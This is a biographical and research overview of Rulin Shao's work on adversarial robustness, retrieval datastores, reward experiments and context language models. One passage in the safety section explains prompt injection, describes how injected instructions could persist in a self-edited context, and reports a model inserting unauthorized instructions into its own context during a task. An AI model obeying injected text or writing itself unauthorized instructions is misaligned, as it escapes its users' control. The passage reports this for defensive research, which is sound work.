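# Rulin Shao: career and research, from adversarial robustness to retrieval and reinforcement learning

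## Education, positions and collaborators

Rulin Shao is a machine-learning researcher and a doctoral student at the University of Washington, where Pang Wei Koh and Luke Zettlemoyer advise her. She works on language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. She mainly studies the text a model is given before it answers and how rewards change the model in training. She is best known for *Spurious Rewards* and MassiveDS. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models get much better at mathematics even when the training signal is random or wrong. MassiveDS, which she and seven co-authors introduced in July 2024, is a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most recently, in *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) described models that freely edit their own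 context, the text from which a model produces its next output.

Nearly all of Shao's research is joint work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists her papers up to September 2025 on its page *Rulin Shao*, and every entry has at least two other authors.

### Xi'an and Carnegie Mellon

Shao studied mathematics as an undergraduate at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China. Her first two papers date from October 2019 and concern federated learning, a way for several institutions to train one model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a central server, which combines them. These changes can still leak some information about the patients. Both papers, co-written with Hui Liu and Dianbo Liu, propose a "stochastic channel-based" scheme to protect privacy. One applies it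 specifically to medical data, and the other combines it with pruning, the removal of parts of a network that contribute little. The Org's *Rulin Shao*, an unsigned career profile, also lists a research assistantship at Harvard University on the same subject, though the evidence for this position is weaker than for the papers.

By 2021 she had moved to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. She wrote three papers that year with Jinfeng Yi, Pin-Yu Chen and Cho-Jui Hsieh, and Zhouxing Shi joined them for two. The first used adversarial perturbations to improve CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites show to keep out automated visitors, by making the text fool programs while staying readable to people. The second measured how well vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, withstand attack. The third examined knowledge distillation,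 in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and when the larger model's resistance to attack carries over to the smaller one.

Shao then took a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Eric Xing advised her. The Org lists her there from September 2021 to January 2023, and the end date fits her own account of starting a job at Amazon that month.

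The main paper from these years is MPCFormer, which she wrote with Xing, Dacheng Li, Hongyi Wang, Han Guo and Hao Zhang. It concerns private inference, in which a user gets an answer from a company's model without showing the company the question, and the company does not have to hand over the model. MPC stands for secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that split every number into pieces that are meaningless on their own. For example, one party might hold 19 and the other −12, which add up to 7. Addition is fast because each party adds its own pieces. Most other operations require the parties to exchange messages, which can make a large model very slow, and speed was one of the paper's stated aims. Shao also worked with Rohan Pandey, Paul Pu Liang, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Louis-Philippe Morency on models that connect images with language.

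### Amazon and long texts

In January 2023 Shao joined Amazon Web Services as a full-time applied scientist. She worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. In September 2023 she began her doctorate at the University of Washington.

Several of her projects that year dealt with long inputs. In June she announced LongChat, a set of long-context models, and LongEval, a benchmark for testing them. LightSeq followed in October, with co-authors including Xing, Dacheng Li and Hao Zhang from the MPCFormer group, as well as Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica. A very long training text does not fit in one processor's memory, so LightSeq splits the text among several. The processors still have to exchange intermediate results, because the model relates words in different parts of the text. A rival approach splits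 up the model's attention heads, the parallel units that relate the words, so the number of heads limits how many processors can share the work. Shao stressed on her homepage that LightSeq does not depend on the model's architecture in this way, and so sets no upper limit on text length.

She gave two talks that October, one at AWS on long-context models and one at the SAMPL Lab on scaling up language models that use retrieval. The second subject became a large part of her doctorate.

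### Retrieval, RLVR and GRPO

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system first searches a collection of text, called a datastore, for the passages that best match the question and gives them to the model. If a museum changed its opening hours last week, the model's training text has only the old hours, but a retrieval system can find the new notice and the model can answer from that. If the search returns the wrong notice, the answer will probably be wrong too.

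Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, using an automatic check to score them. Conference slides from the University of Washington use mathematics as the example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model asked for 17 × 24 would earn 1 for answering 408, even if its working was muddled.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is one method for turning such rewards into changes in the model. The model answers the same question several times, and the method scores each answer against the rest of the group:

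$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question because no attempt did better than another.

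Papers in this field, including her own, credit GRPO to "Shao et al., 2024". This refers to Zhihong Shao, the first author of the DeepSeekMath paper, not Rulin Shao.

### Washington and Meta

On her homepage, Shao describes her interest as "the synergy between information retrieval and generative models". Her advisers, Koh and Zettlemoyer, co-authored all the main papers of her doctorate: MassiveDS, *Spurious Rewards*, the search model ReasonIR, the research agent DR Tulu and the work on Context Language Models. Sewon Min co-authored the first four.

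Akari Asai, Jacqueline He and Weijia Shi worked with Shao on MassiveDS and then on OpenScholar, which appeared in November 2024. OpenScholar answers research questions by finding relevant passages in the scientific literature and synthesizing them. Asai led the project, and Shao is third of 25 authors. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained their agent partly on questions that real users had asked OpenScholar.

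Shao's role in DataComp-LM (June 2024) was much smaller, or at least much harder to determine, since she is the 28th of 59 authors. DataComp-LM studies training data by holding the training procedure fixed and varying the text, so that any difference between two finished models comes from the data. Shao and many of the same people also wrote a study of how reliably researchers can predict a language model's performance as they scale up its training.

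In 2025 Shao's collaborations expanded into reinforcement learning. Shuyue Stella Li, Rui Xin, Scott Geng and Yiping Wang are listed after her on *Spurious Rewards*. Another co-author is Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tulu 3*, the 2024 paper that the Washington slides cite when introducing RLVR. Shao also continued smaller collaborations on retrieval that year. With Xinxi Lyu, Michael Duan, Min and Koh, she reported that a simple form of retrieval improves results on reasoning-heavy benchmarks. She also worked with Chien-Yu Lin and others on speeding up retrieval by fetching material ahead of time.

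She began at Meta in June 2024 as an intern at FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research laboratory. That September she became a visiting researcher, working with Mike Lewis and Scott Yih, who publishes as Wen-tau Yih. Two papers with Yih address language models' tendency to state false things fluently. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, led by Mingda Chen, gives a model a separate memory to draw on while it writes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from August 2025 with Xilun Chen as first author, trains models that reason before answering to get their facts right. Shao is fourth author of one and fifth of the other, so neither is primarily her project. A second bibliography, *Rulin Shao* on CSAuthors, also lists TruthRL, on reinforcement learning for truthful models, and SCRIBES, on extracting data from web pages at scale, both from the following months.

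The news on Shao's homepage ends in September 2024, when she was a second-year student, but her later papers list more recent affiliations. She is one of four joint first authors of DR Tulu, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026. Several of her co-authors list the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, alongside their university, while Shao lists only the University of Washington. Context Language Models, dated September 30, 2026, lists her as first and corresponding author, affiliated with both the University of Washington and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, but does not give her job title at Meta. Her co-authors include Lewis and Yih, whom she had joined as a visitor two years earlier, and Zettlemoyer, who has the same two affiliations as Shao. The acknowledgements list funding from two Singaporean government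 bodies, through a program for visiting professors in AI, and from the AI2050 program at Schmidt Sciences.

### Statements on research practice and safety

In *Spurious Rewards*, a web post that accompanies the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues question the conventional wisdom on RLVR and ask whether other models would also gain from broken rewards. In the abstract for a seminar at MIT CSAIL, *Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR*, the speaker goes further, calling it "risky to draw general RLVR conclusions based on a single model family". The speaker reasons that if almost any reward improves one model but the same rewards do little for others, the gains reflect something special about the model rather than the method. The speaker therefore recommends testing new training methods on several kinds of model, where much of the field had settled on one. MIT CSAIL lists the speaker's university,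 Washington, but not their name. The abstract refers to the paper as "our recent work", so the words are Shao's or a co-author's.

In the paper on Context Language Models, Shao and twelve co-authors warn that giving a model write access to its own context gives attackers another way to attack it. In prompt injection, the familiar form of attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and a model that reads the page obeys it as if it came from the user. A model that edits its own context might copy such an instruction into its notes, where it would continue to affect the model turn after turn. The model can also introduce unauthorized instructions itself. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from September 2026 on cases in which a model did this while summarizing its earlier work, and the instructions then affected how it carried out the task. They call for defences that protect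 the integrity of the context while leaving the model free to manage it, but leave building them to future work.

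## Comparing existing models: attacks on image classifiers and the size of a datastore

In two of her main studies, Shao and her co-authors measured models that other people had already trained. A 2021 study compares types of image model under attack, and a 2024 study gives language models increasingly large collections of text, called datastores, to search. The studies offer different kinds of evidence because two finished image models differ in many ways at once, whereas the size of a datastore can change while everything else stays the same.

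### Vision transformers under attack

For about a decade, the leading image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches and uses attention to relate them. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ViTs are harder to fool than convolutional networks. The 2022 journal version adds newer models and a reply to an early critic.

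In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can work out how each pixel affects its answer. The attacker looks for the altered picture $x'$ that maximizes the model's error $L$ on the correct label $y$, without changing any pixel of the original $x$ by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) approaches the maximum in small steps, 40 in this study. AutoAttack combines four attacks and is usually the harder test. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot look inside the target, so they alter the picture to fool a different model and hope it fools the target too. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, no change within a certain distance alters the answer.

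The team downloaded 20 public models for the main comparison. The models included plain ViTs, ViTs with convolutional or other local parts, convolutional networks from the old VGG16 to the recent ConvNeXt, and MLP-Mixer, which works on patches like ViTs but relates them without attention. All classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

The best-matched pair is DeiT-S/16, a ViT with 22 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and ResNet50-32x4d, a convolutional network with 25 million. Both were trained only on ImageNet, and they are almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly.

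| Largest change to a pixel | DeiT-S/16, PGD | ResNet50-32x4d, PGD | DeiT-S/16, AutoAttack | ResNet50-32x4d, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.001 | 48.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.003 | 17.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level. The ViT's lead is large at that size but almost disappears at 0.003, where DeiT-S/16 classified about 12 of 1,000 pictures correctly under AutoAttack and the ResNet classified 2. At 0.01, every model that Shao's team tested with AutoAttack scored below 1%. Perturbation size may also explain why Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, concluded from six white-box attacks that ViTs are just as vulnerable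 as convolutional networks.

ViTs also did better in the transfer attacks. Pictures altered to fool convolutional networks seldom fooled ViTs, while pictures altered to fool ViTs fooled other models more often.

For the certified test, the team added random noise to many copies of each picture, cleaned the copies with a denoising network and let the classifier vote. If the top answer gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, the guaranteed radius is

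$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. At the study's noise level of 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% guarantees a radius of 0.32. This radius limits the combined change to all pixels, so it is not comparable with $\epsilon$. At a radius of 0.5, DeiT-S/16 had 44.8% certified accuracy and a ResNet-50 had 26.8%. Some of that gap may come from the denoiser, because the team found it harder to train a good one for the ResNets.

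### Fine patterns, added convolutions and training

Shao and colleagues explained the ViTs' lead by the frequency of the image patterns that models learn. High-frequency patterns are fine details, such as thin lines and grain, where brightness changes sharply over a few pixels. Low-frequency patterns are broad shapes and gradual shading. Convolutional networks can learn fine patterns that happen to correlate with a label but mean little to a person, and a tiny perturbation can disrupt those patterns.

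To test this, the team made a PGD perturbation, separated its frequencies, and added only the low or only the high ones to the image. When they raised the attack size from 0.001 to 0.01, the low-frequency part lowered accuracy about equally for both types of model, by 16.1 percentage points for ViT-B/16 and 16.0 for ResNet50-32x4d. The high-frequency part lowered the ViT's accuracy from 66.3% to 33.4% and the ResNet's from 47.7% to 3.3%. Pictures of what the first layers had learned also fit the explanation, since edges and lines were clearer in the convolutional networks.

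Adding convolutional blocks to a ViT made it more accurate but easier to fool. With ResNet blocks in front, ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0% on unaltered pictures but fell from 39.8% to 27.7% under AutoAttack at 0.001. Transformers were not always robust, even in Shao's own data. Swin-S/4, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, scored only 7.9% under the same attack, below the ordinary ResNet in the table.

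Robustness also depends heavily on training. DeiT-B/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-SAM-B/16 share one basic design and have 87 million parameters each, but under AutoAttack at 0.001 they scored 20.4%, 39.8% and 59.8%. This 39-point spread is more than twice the 17-point gap between DeiT-S/16 and the ResNet. ViT-SAM-B/16 scored highest because it was trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions where small changes to the model's parameters do little harm. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, scored 34.5%, higher than DeiT-S/16.

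Larger pre-training sets did not help the convolutional networks. Two networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million pictures scored 6.5% and 8.1%, while the ResNet without pre-training scored 13.2%. More data may help with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), one size of ViT has an average error of 28.9% on such pictures after pre-training on 400 million examples from the MetaCLIP collection, and 24.9% after pre-training on the full collection. This test differs from an attack because nobody chose the damage to fool the model.

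Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures so that it learns to cope with them, removed the ViT's lead. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the team trained a ViT and a large convolutional network, WideResNet, against changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03). With the better of two training methods, the ViT scored 49.2% under AutoAttack and WideResNet scored 49.3%. The team trained for only 20 passes through the data to save money, and suggested that the ViT might need more data or time.

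### The critics and the question today

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) considered Shao's preprint one of two unfair comparisons, because the models differed in size and training. They trained DeiT-S, a ViT, and ResNet-50 themselves for 100 passes each through ImageNet. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%, a much smaller gap than between the similar pair in Shao's preprint.

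Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially, against changes of up to 4/255, and the ViT led by 35.5% to 26.4%. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, a function that sets negative signals inside the network to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, the smooth function that the ViT uses, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%. The training recipes still differed in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the ViT's optimizer, so each model kept its own.

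Shao and colleagues replied that using the same training recipe for every model can favor one type, and that it is better to compare models tuned separately by their designers. Their approach is reasonable for someone choosing between finished models, but it cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Bai's experiment is stronger evidence about that effect.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, changed the attack instead. PGD alters every pixel slightly, while Patch-Fool alters one patch, 1/196 of the picture, by any amount, and picks a patch to which the model gives a lot of attention. DeiT-S scored 16.3 points below ResNet-50 under this attack, but 18.7 points above it under PGD. In milder versions, the ranking depended on how many pixels in the patch changed and by how much. Patch attacks do not always favor convolutional networks. With a different one, Bai's team found DeiT-S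 ahead by 47.7% to 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% after they gave it some of the training on distorted and mixed pictures that DeiT-S had received.

Research on robustness to unusual pictures, rather than to attacks, developed similarly. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built convolutional networks that matched or beat transformers by using patch inputs, larger filters and fewer activation and normalization layers. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found no clear winner.

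The question is not fully settled. A review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), concludes that early claims for ViTs often rested on unfair comparisons and that convolutional networks can match or beat them under strong attacks. It also describes ViTs as vulnerable to changes in phase, the part of a picture's frequency description that carries its overall structure. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), by contrast, finds that ViTs tend to use more robust features than convolutional networks, with some strong exceptions. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) recommends paying more attention to low and middle frequencies when defending adversarially trained models, so fine patterns are only part of the problem.

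Defended models have become much stronger. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 keeps about 50% accuracy against attacks of size 4/255, where both of Bai's undefended models scored zero. But the ResNet-101 in the same study had a shorter training schedule and a different optimizer, so the models being compared were still trained differently. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that such comparisons mostly measure performance and do not analyze what attention does during adversarial training. Shao's measurements still hold for tiny changes to undefended models, but they do not show that attention is the cause.

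Shao's other two papers from 2021 also deal with adversarial perturbations. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) found in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that a small model trained by distillation can learn a larger model's accuracy without its resistance to attack. They therefore also trained the small model to match how the larger one's error responds to changes in each pixel, which raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 1.5% to 37.5%. In *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested their CAPTCHAs on a range of programs, which generally solved fewer than one in a million, though that result applies only to the programs of 2021.

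### MassiveDS: a larger collection to search

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model's answers change as its datastore grows. The datastore it uses, MassiveDS, has 1.4 trillion tokens, while many earlier systems searched only Wikipedia, which has fewer than 5 billion. About 83% of MassiveDS is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer forums.

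A small model called Contriever turns the question and each passage of up to 256 words into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. The system then finds the three passages whose vectors best match the question's and places them in front of the question.

The team tested seven datastore sizes, from 1% to 100% of the full collection, with three random draws for the smaller ones. They indexed everything once and retrieved the best 1,000 passages for each question. They then removed duplicates and copies of test questions, and dropped passages at random to imitate a smaller datastore. Building a separate index for each sample would have meant processing about six times the full collection, and more again for every change in filtering.

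This works because a passage's score does not depend on which other passages are in the datastore. For example, keeping each of the 1,000 passages with a probability of 10% imitates a datastore one-tenth the size. About 100 passages remain, and the best three of these are also the best three in the imitated datastore. The method fails only if fewer than three remain. Even at 1%, which leaves about ten on average, the chance that at least three remain is 99.7%. The method reduced computation more than tenfold.

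The next table shows the effect of the full datastore on Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain mostly factual questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MedQA uses questions from medical exams. Scores are percentages.

| Test | No retrieval | Best single source | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.9 (Wikipedia) | 77.0 |
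| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 (Wikipedia) | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 (Wikipedia or books) | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 39.8 (books) | 39.4 |

On the two factual tests, scores kept rising with datastore size. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, Llama-2 7B beat Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B, neither of which used retrieval. Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, matched Pythia-12B at about 100 billion tokens and passed it with more. On MMLU and MedQA, retrieval did not make a smaller model outperform a larger one.

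Adding more text to a datastore can keep improving a model's scores, but only slightly. In a side test with a random tenth of MassiveDS, Llama-2 7B scored 33.2% on Natural Questions and 49.2% on MMLU. If the set-ups are otherwise comparable, the other nine-tenths added 1.4 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 points on MMLU.

The team also measured how well the models predict ordinary text, and here the gains showed no sign of levelling off. But much of the benefit came from passages that shared wording with the text to be predicted. The benefit shrank as the team filtered out these overlaps more strictly, though some remained even under the strictest filter.

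Building a datastore takes much less computation than training a language model. Shao and colleagues estimate that, per token, training takes six operations for each of the model's parameters, while indexing takes two for each parameter of the small retriever. By this estimate, indexing all of MassiveDS takes about 0.6% as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out the computation needed during use, when every question requires a search and a longer input.

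The random draws change little besides the amount of text, so the curves are good evidence that a larger datastore causes better factual answers, at least with these models and this retriever. The curves do not show why the gains on MMLU and MedQA were small. The team suspected that these tests demand more reasoning and that MassiveDS lacked suitable sources, such as textbooks.

### Better text for harder questions

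Lyu and Duan led a follow-up on the second suspicion, *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), with Shao as third of five authors. The team's datastore, CompactDS, has 380 billion words. They cut its main web source from 894 billion words to 172 billion by keeping only higher-quality pages, and added educational text from digitized PDFs.

They also made the search practical. An exact search of MassiveDS needs over 12 terabytes of memory to avoid delays of several minutes. CompactDS first searches compressed vectors, which fit in 456 gigabytes, and then uses a stronger model to rerank the best candidates. A search takes less than a second.

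With ten passages per question, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 68.9% to 75.3% on MMLU and from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version with ten choices per question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its score rose from 46.9% to 55.9%. Retrieval can therefore help with questions that need reasoning, despite doubts raised by earlier work. On MMLU, even the compressed search alone beat MassiveDS by an average of 1.7 points across four subject groups, although MassiveDS did better in the humanities.

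CompactDS differs from MassiveDS in its filtering, sources and search method, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered most. Tests of single sources suggest that the right material matters more than size, though no single source was best on every test. Educational text alone raised the MMLU Pro score to 47.4%, close to the whole collection's 47.7% with the same search method. Mathematical text alone raised the MATH score to 52.7%, above the whole collection's 50.3%.

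The larger Llama 3.3 70B did worse with retrieval in all three subjects of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by searching the web. Its chemistry score fell from 50.8% to 45.4%. It still gained from retrieval on MMLU Pro and MATH.

Lyu and colleagues also compared CompactDS with Google Search. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.1% with CompactDS and 51.3% with Google. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the team dropped any web paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, but applied a looser rule to their own datastore. Without that filter, the MMLU Pro score with Google rose from 42.8% to 46.4%, still well below the 53.1% with CompactDS. With QwQ 32B, a stronger reasoning model, CompactDS and Google performed about equally well.

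Choosing better passages could still improve results a lot. When the team used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.1% on MMLU Pro, above the 57.8% that the 70B model scored without retrieval. This is an upper limit, because a real system doesn't have the answers in advance. ReasonIR, another of Shao's projects from 2025, aims to improve the model that searches for passages.

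## Training experiments with random and incorrect rewards

The image models in Shao's 2021 study differed in both design and training, so it was hard to tell what made some of them more robust. In *Spurious Rewards*, she and her co-authors trained the models themselves and tried to vary only the reward. They wanted to know how little information a reward can carry and still improve a model. Shao is one of four equal first authors. The team released the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

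### Five rewards for one model

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Final score (%) |
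|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | it matches the correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format | it puts any final answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The random reward is the cleanest test because it did not require changing the training questions. For the incorrect labels, the team kept only the questions on which the model's majority vote was wrong, so the questions changed along with the reward. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points when an answer's chance of a random reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%, though at different speeds. When there was no chance of a reward, accuracy did not change.

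The revised abstract repeats the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points. The first announced gains were lower. Co-author Nathan Lambert listed 24.6 points for true answers and 15.8 for random rewards in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, from May 2025.

Other models behaved differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained 15.5 points from true answers but almost nothing from spurious rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most 7.4 points from the more informative rewards, and spurious rewards either failed to improve it or made it worse. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly only from non-random rewards.

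The gains also depended on the test. AIME is an American high-school math competition, and each year's set has 30 questions, worth 3.3 points each. On the 2024 set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when rewards were based on true answers and 10.2 when they were either random or incorrect. On the 2025 set, which was released after the model, every reward except those based on true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

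### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

The model's frequent use of a method that works well is not enough to explain the effect of random rewards. A coin toss rewards that method more often than any other, but Shao and colleagues point out in their slides that it also penalizes the method more often. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, so under random rewards the expected score of every answer is zero. Over many questions, the increases and decreases in the method's probability should cancel.

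Shao and colleagues traced the imbalance to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far training can move the model at once. The model writes a batch of answers, and the training program then makes several updates using the same batch. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the model wrote the answer:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, \qquad J = \min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

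Here $A$ is the answer's score and $\epsilon$ is the clip range, 0.2 in these experiments. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Training adjusts the model to increase the sum of $J$ over all tokens.

A positive score pushes a token's probability up and a negative score pushes it down, but clipping stops each push once the probability has moved 20% from its old value in that direction. Between these limits, random scores push equally in both directions. Beyond either limit, only the pushes back towards the old value remain.

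That pull varies with a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the token never reaches the zone where only downward pushes remain. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where only upward pushes remain. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so even a small rise can leave it with only downward pushes. Shao and colleagues argue that the overall effect favors whatever the model was already likely to write.

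### Reasoning in code

This would improve a model's score only if its habits were good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual habit that the team called code reasoning. In 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, it wrote a Python program and predicted the output, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program and gave the result correctly to 14 decimal places.

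Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it were right 28.0% of the time. (A table in the June 2025 version has 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, and random rewards raised it to 95.6%. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from words to code. When the model was trained with true answers, code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests it was learning more than just to use code.

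When the team made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama models and OLMo2-7B did not write code on their own. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version with further training, used code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40.0% of those without.

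Code reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When the team gave no reward to answers containing code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect labels helped as much as before on MATH-500. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the model, so training may strengthen several useful behaviors at once.

### Training without clipping

If clipping produces the gains from random rewards, removing it should eliminate them, and on average it did. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but without it accuracy did not reliably improve and code use did not rise.

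The team avoided clipping in three ways. Two allowed only one update per batch, which kept probabilities from drifting from their old values but also meant an eighth as many updates. In the third, the team switched clipping off and kept the number of updates the same. Those runs varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. The experiment is evidence that clipping contributes to the gains, but it does not show that the gains require it.

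Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found similar instability with the same model. Under random rewards, GRPO raised accuracy in one run and lowered it in another that differed only in its random seed. Two other training algorithms, RLoo and REBEL, left accuracy flat, as theory predicts. The team also tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good choices, and it drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. These results are good evidence for the bias Shao's team described, but they also make a large gain from random rewards look less dependable.

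### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the models' scores before training were well below those from the models' developers or from standardized evaluations. A model can score badly because of an unsuitable prompt or because the checking program cannot find its final answer. If training mainly fixes such problems, a better test set-up could produce the same gains without training.

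In Shao's own data, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% with the original prompt and 63.2% with one from SimpleRL-Zoo, another research project. From that higher baseline, the gain would be 15.3 points for true answers, 10.3 for incorrect labels, 7.6 for random rewards and zero for format rewards. This correction is rough because the trained models were scored with the original prompt.

In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team reported that their results held when they repeated the training with several prompts. According to the paper, three of the prompts led to similar final scores despite different starting points. The team also put a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, in front of each question, and the untrained model's score rose by 19.4 points to 68.8%. They called this a spurious prompt. Other random passages did not always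 help.

Better formatting does not explain that result. The checking program could read 84.1% of the answers after the nonsense filler text and 93.1% with a detailed prompt, yet the detailed prompt scored only 61.6%. But the post also strengthens the critics' main point, since the filler text scored within two points of training on random rewards. Both sides agree that the model was already capable of much of the improvement. The gain over a well-prompted model is much smaller than the headline figure.

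### Had the model seen the test?

A model may also do well on a test because its training text included the questions, which is called contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any problem from a test released in May 2025, after both models were released.

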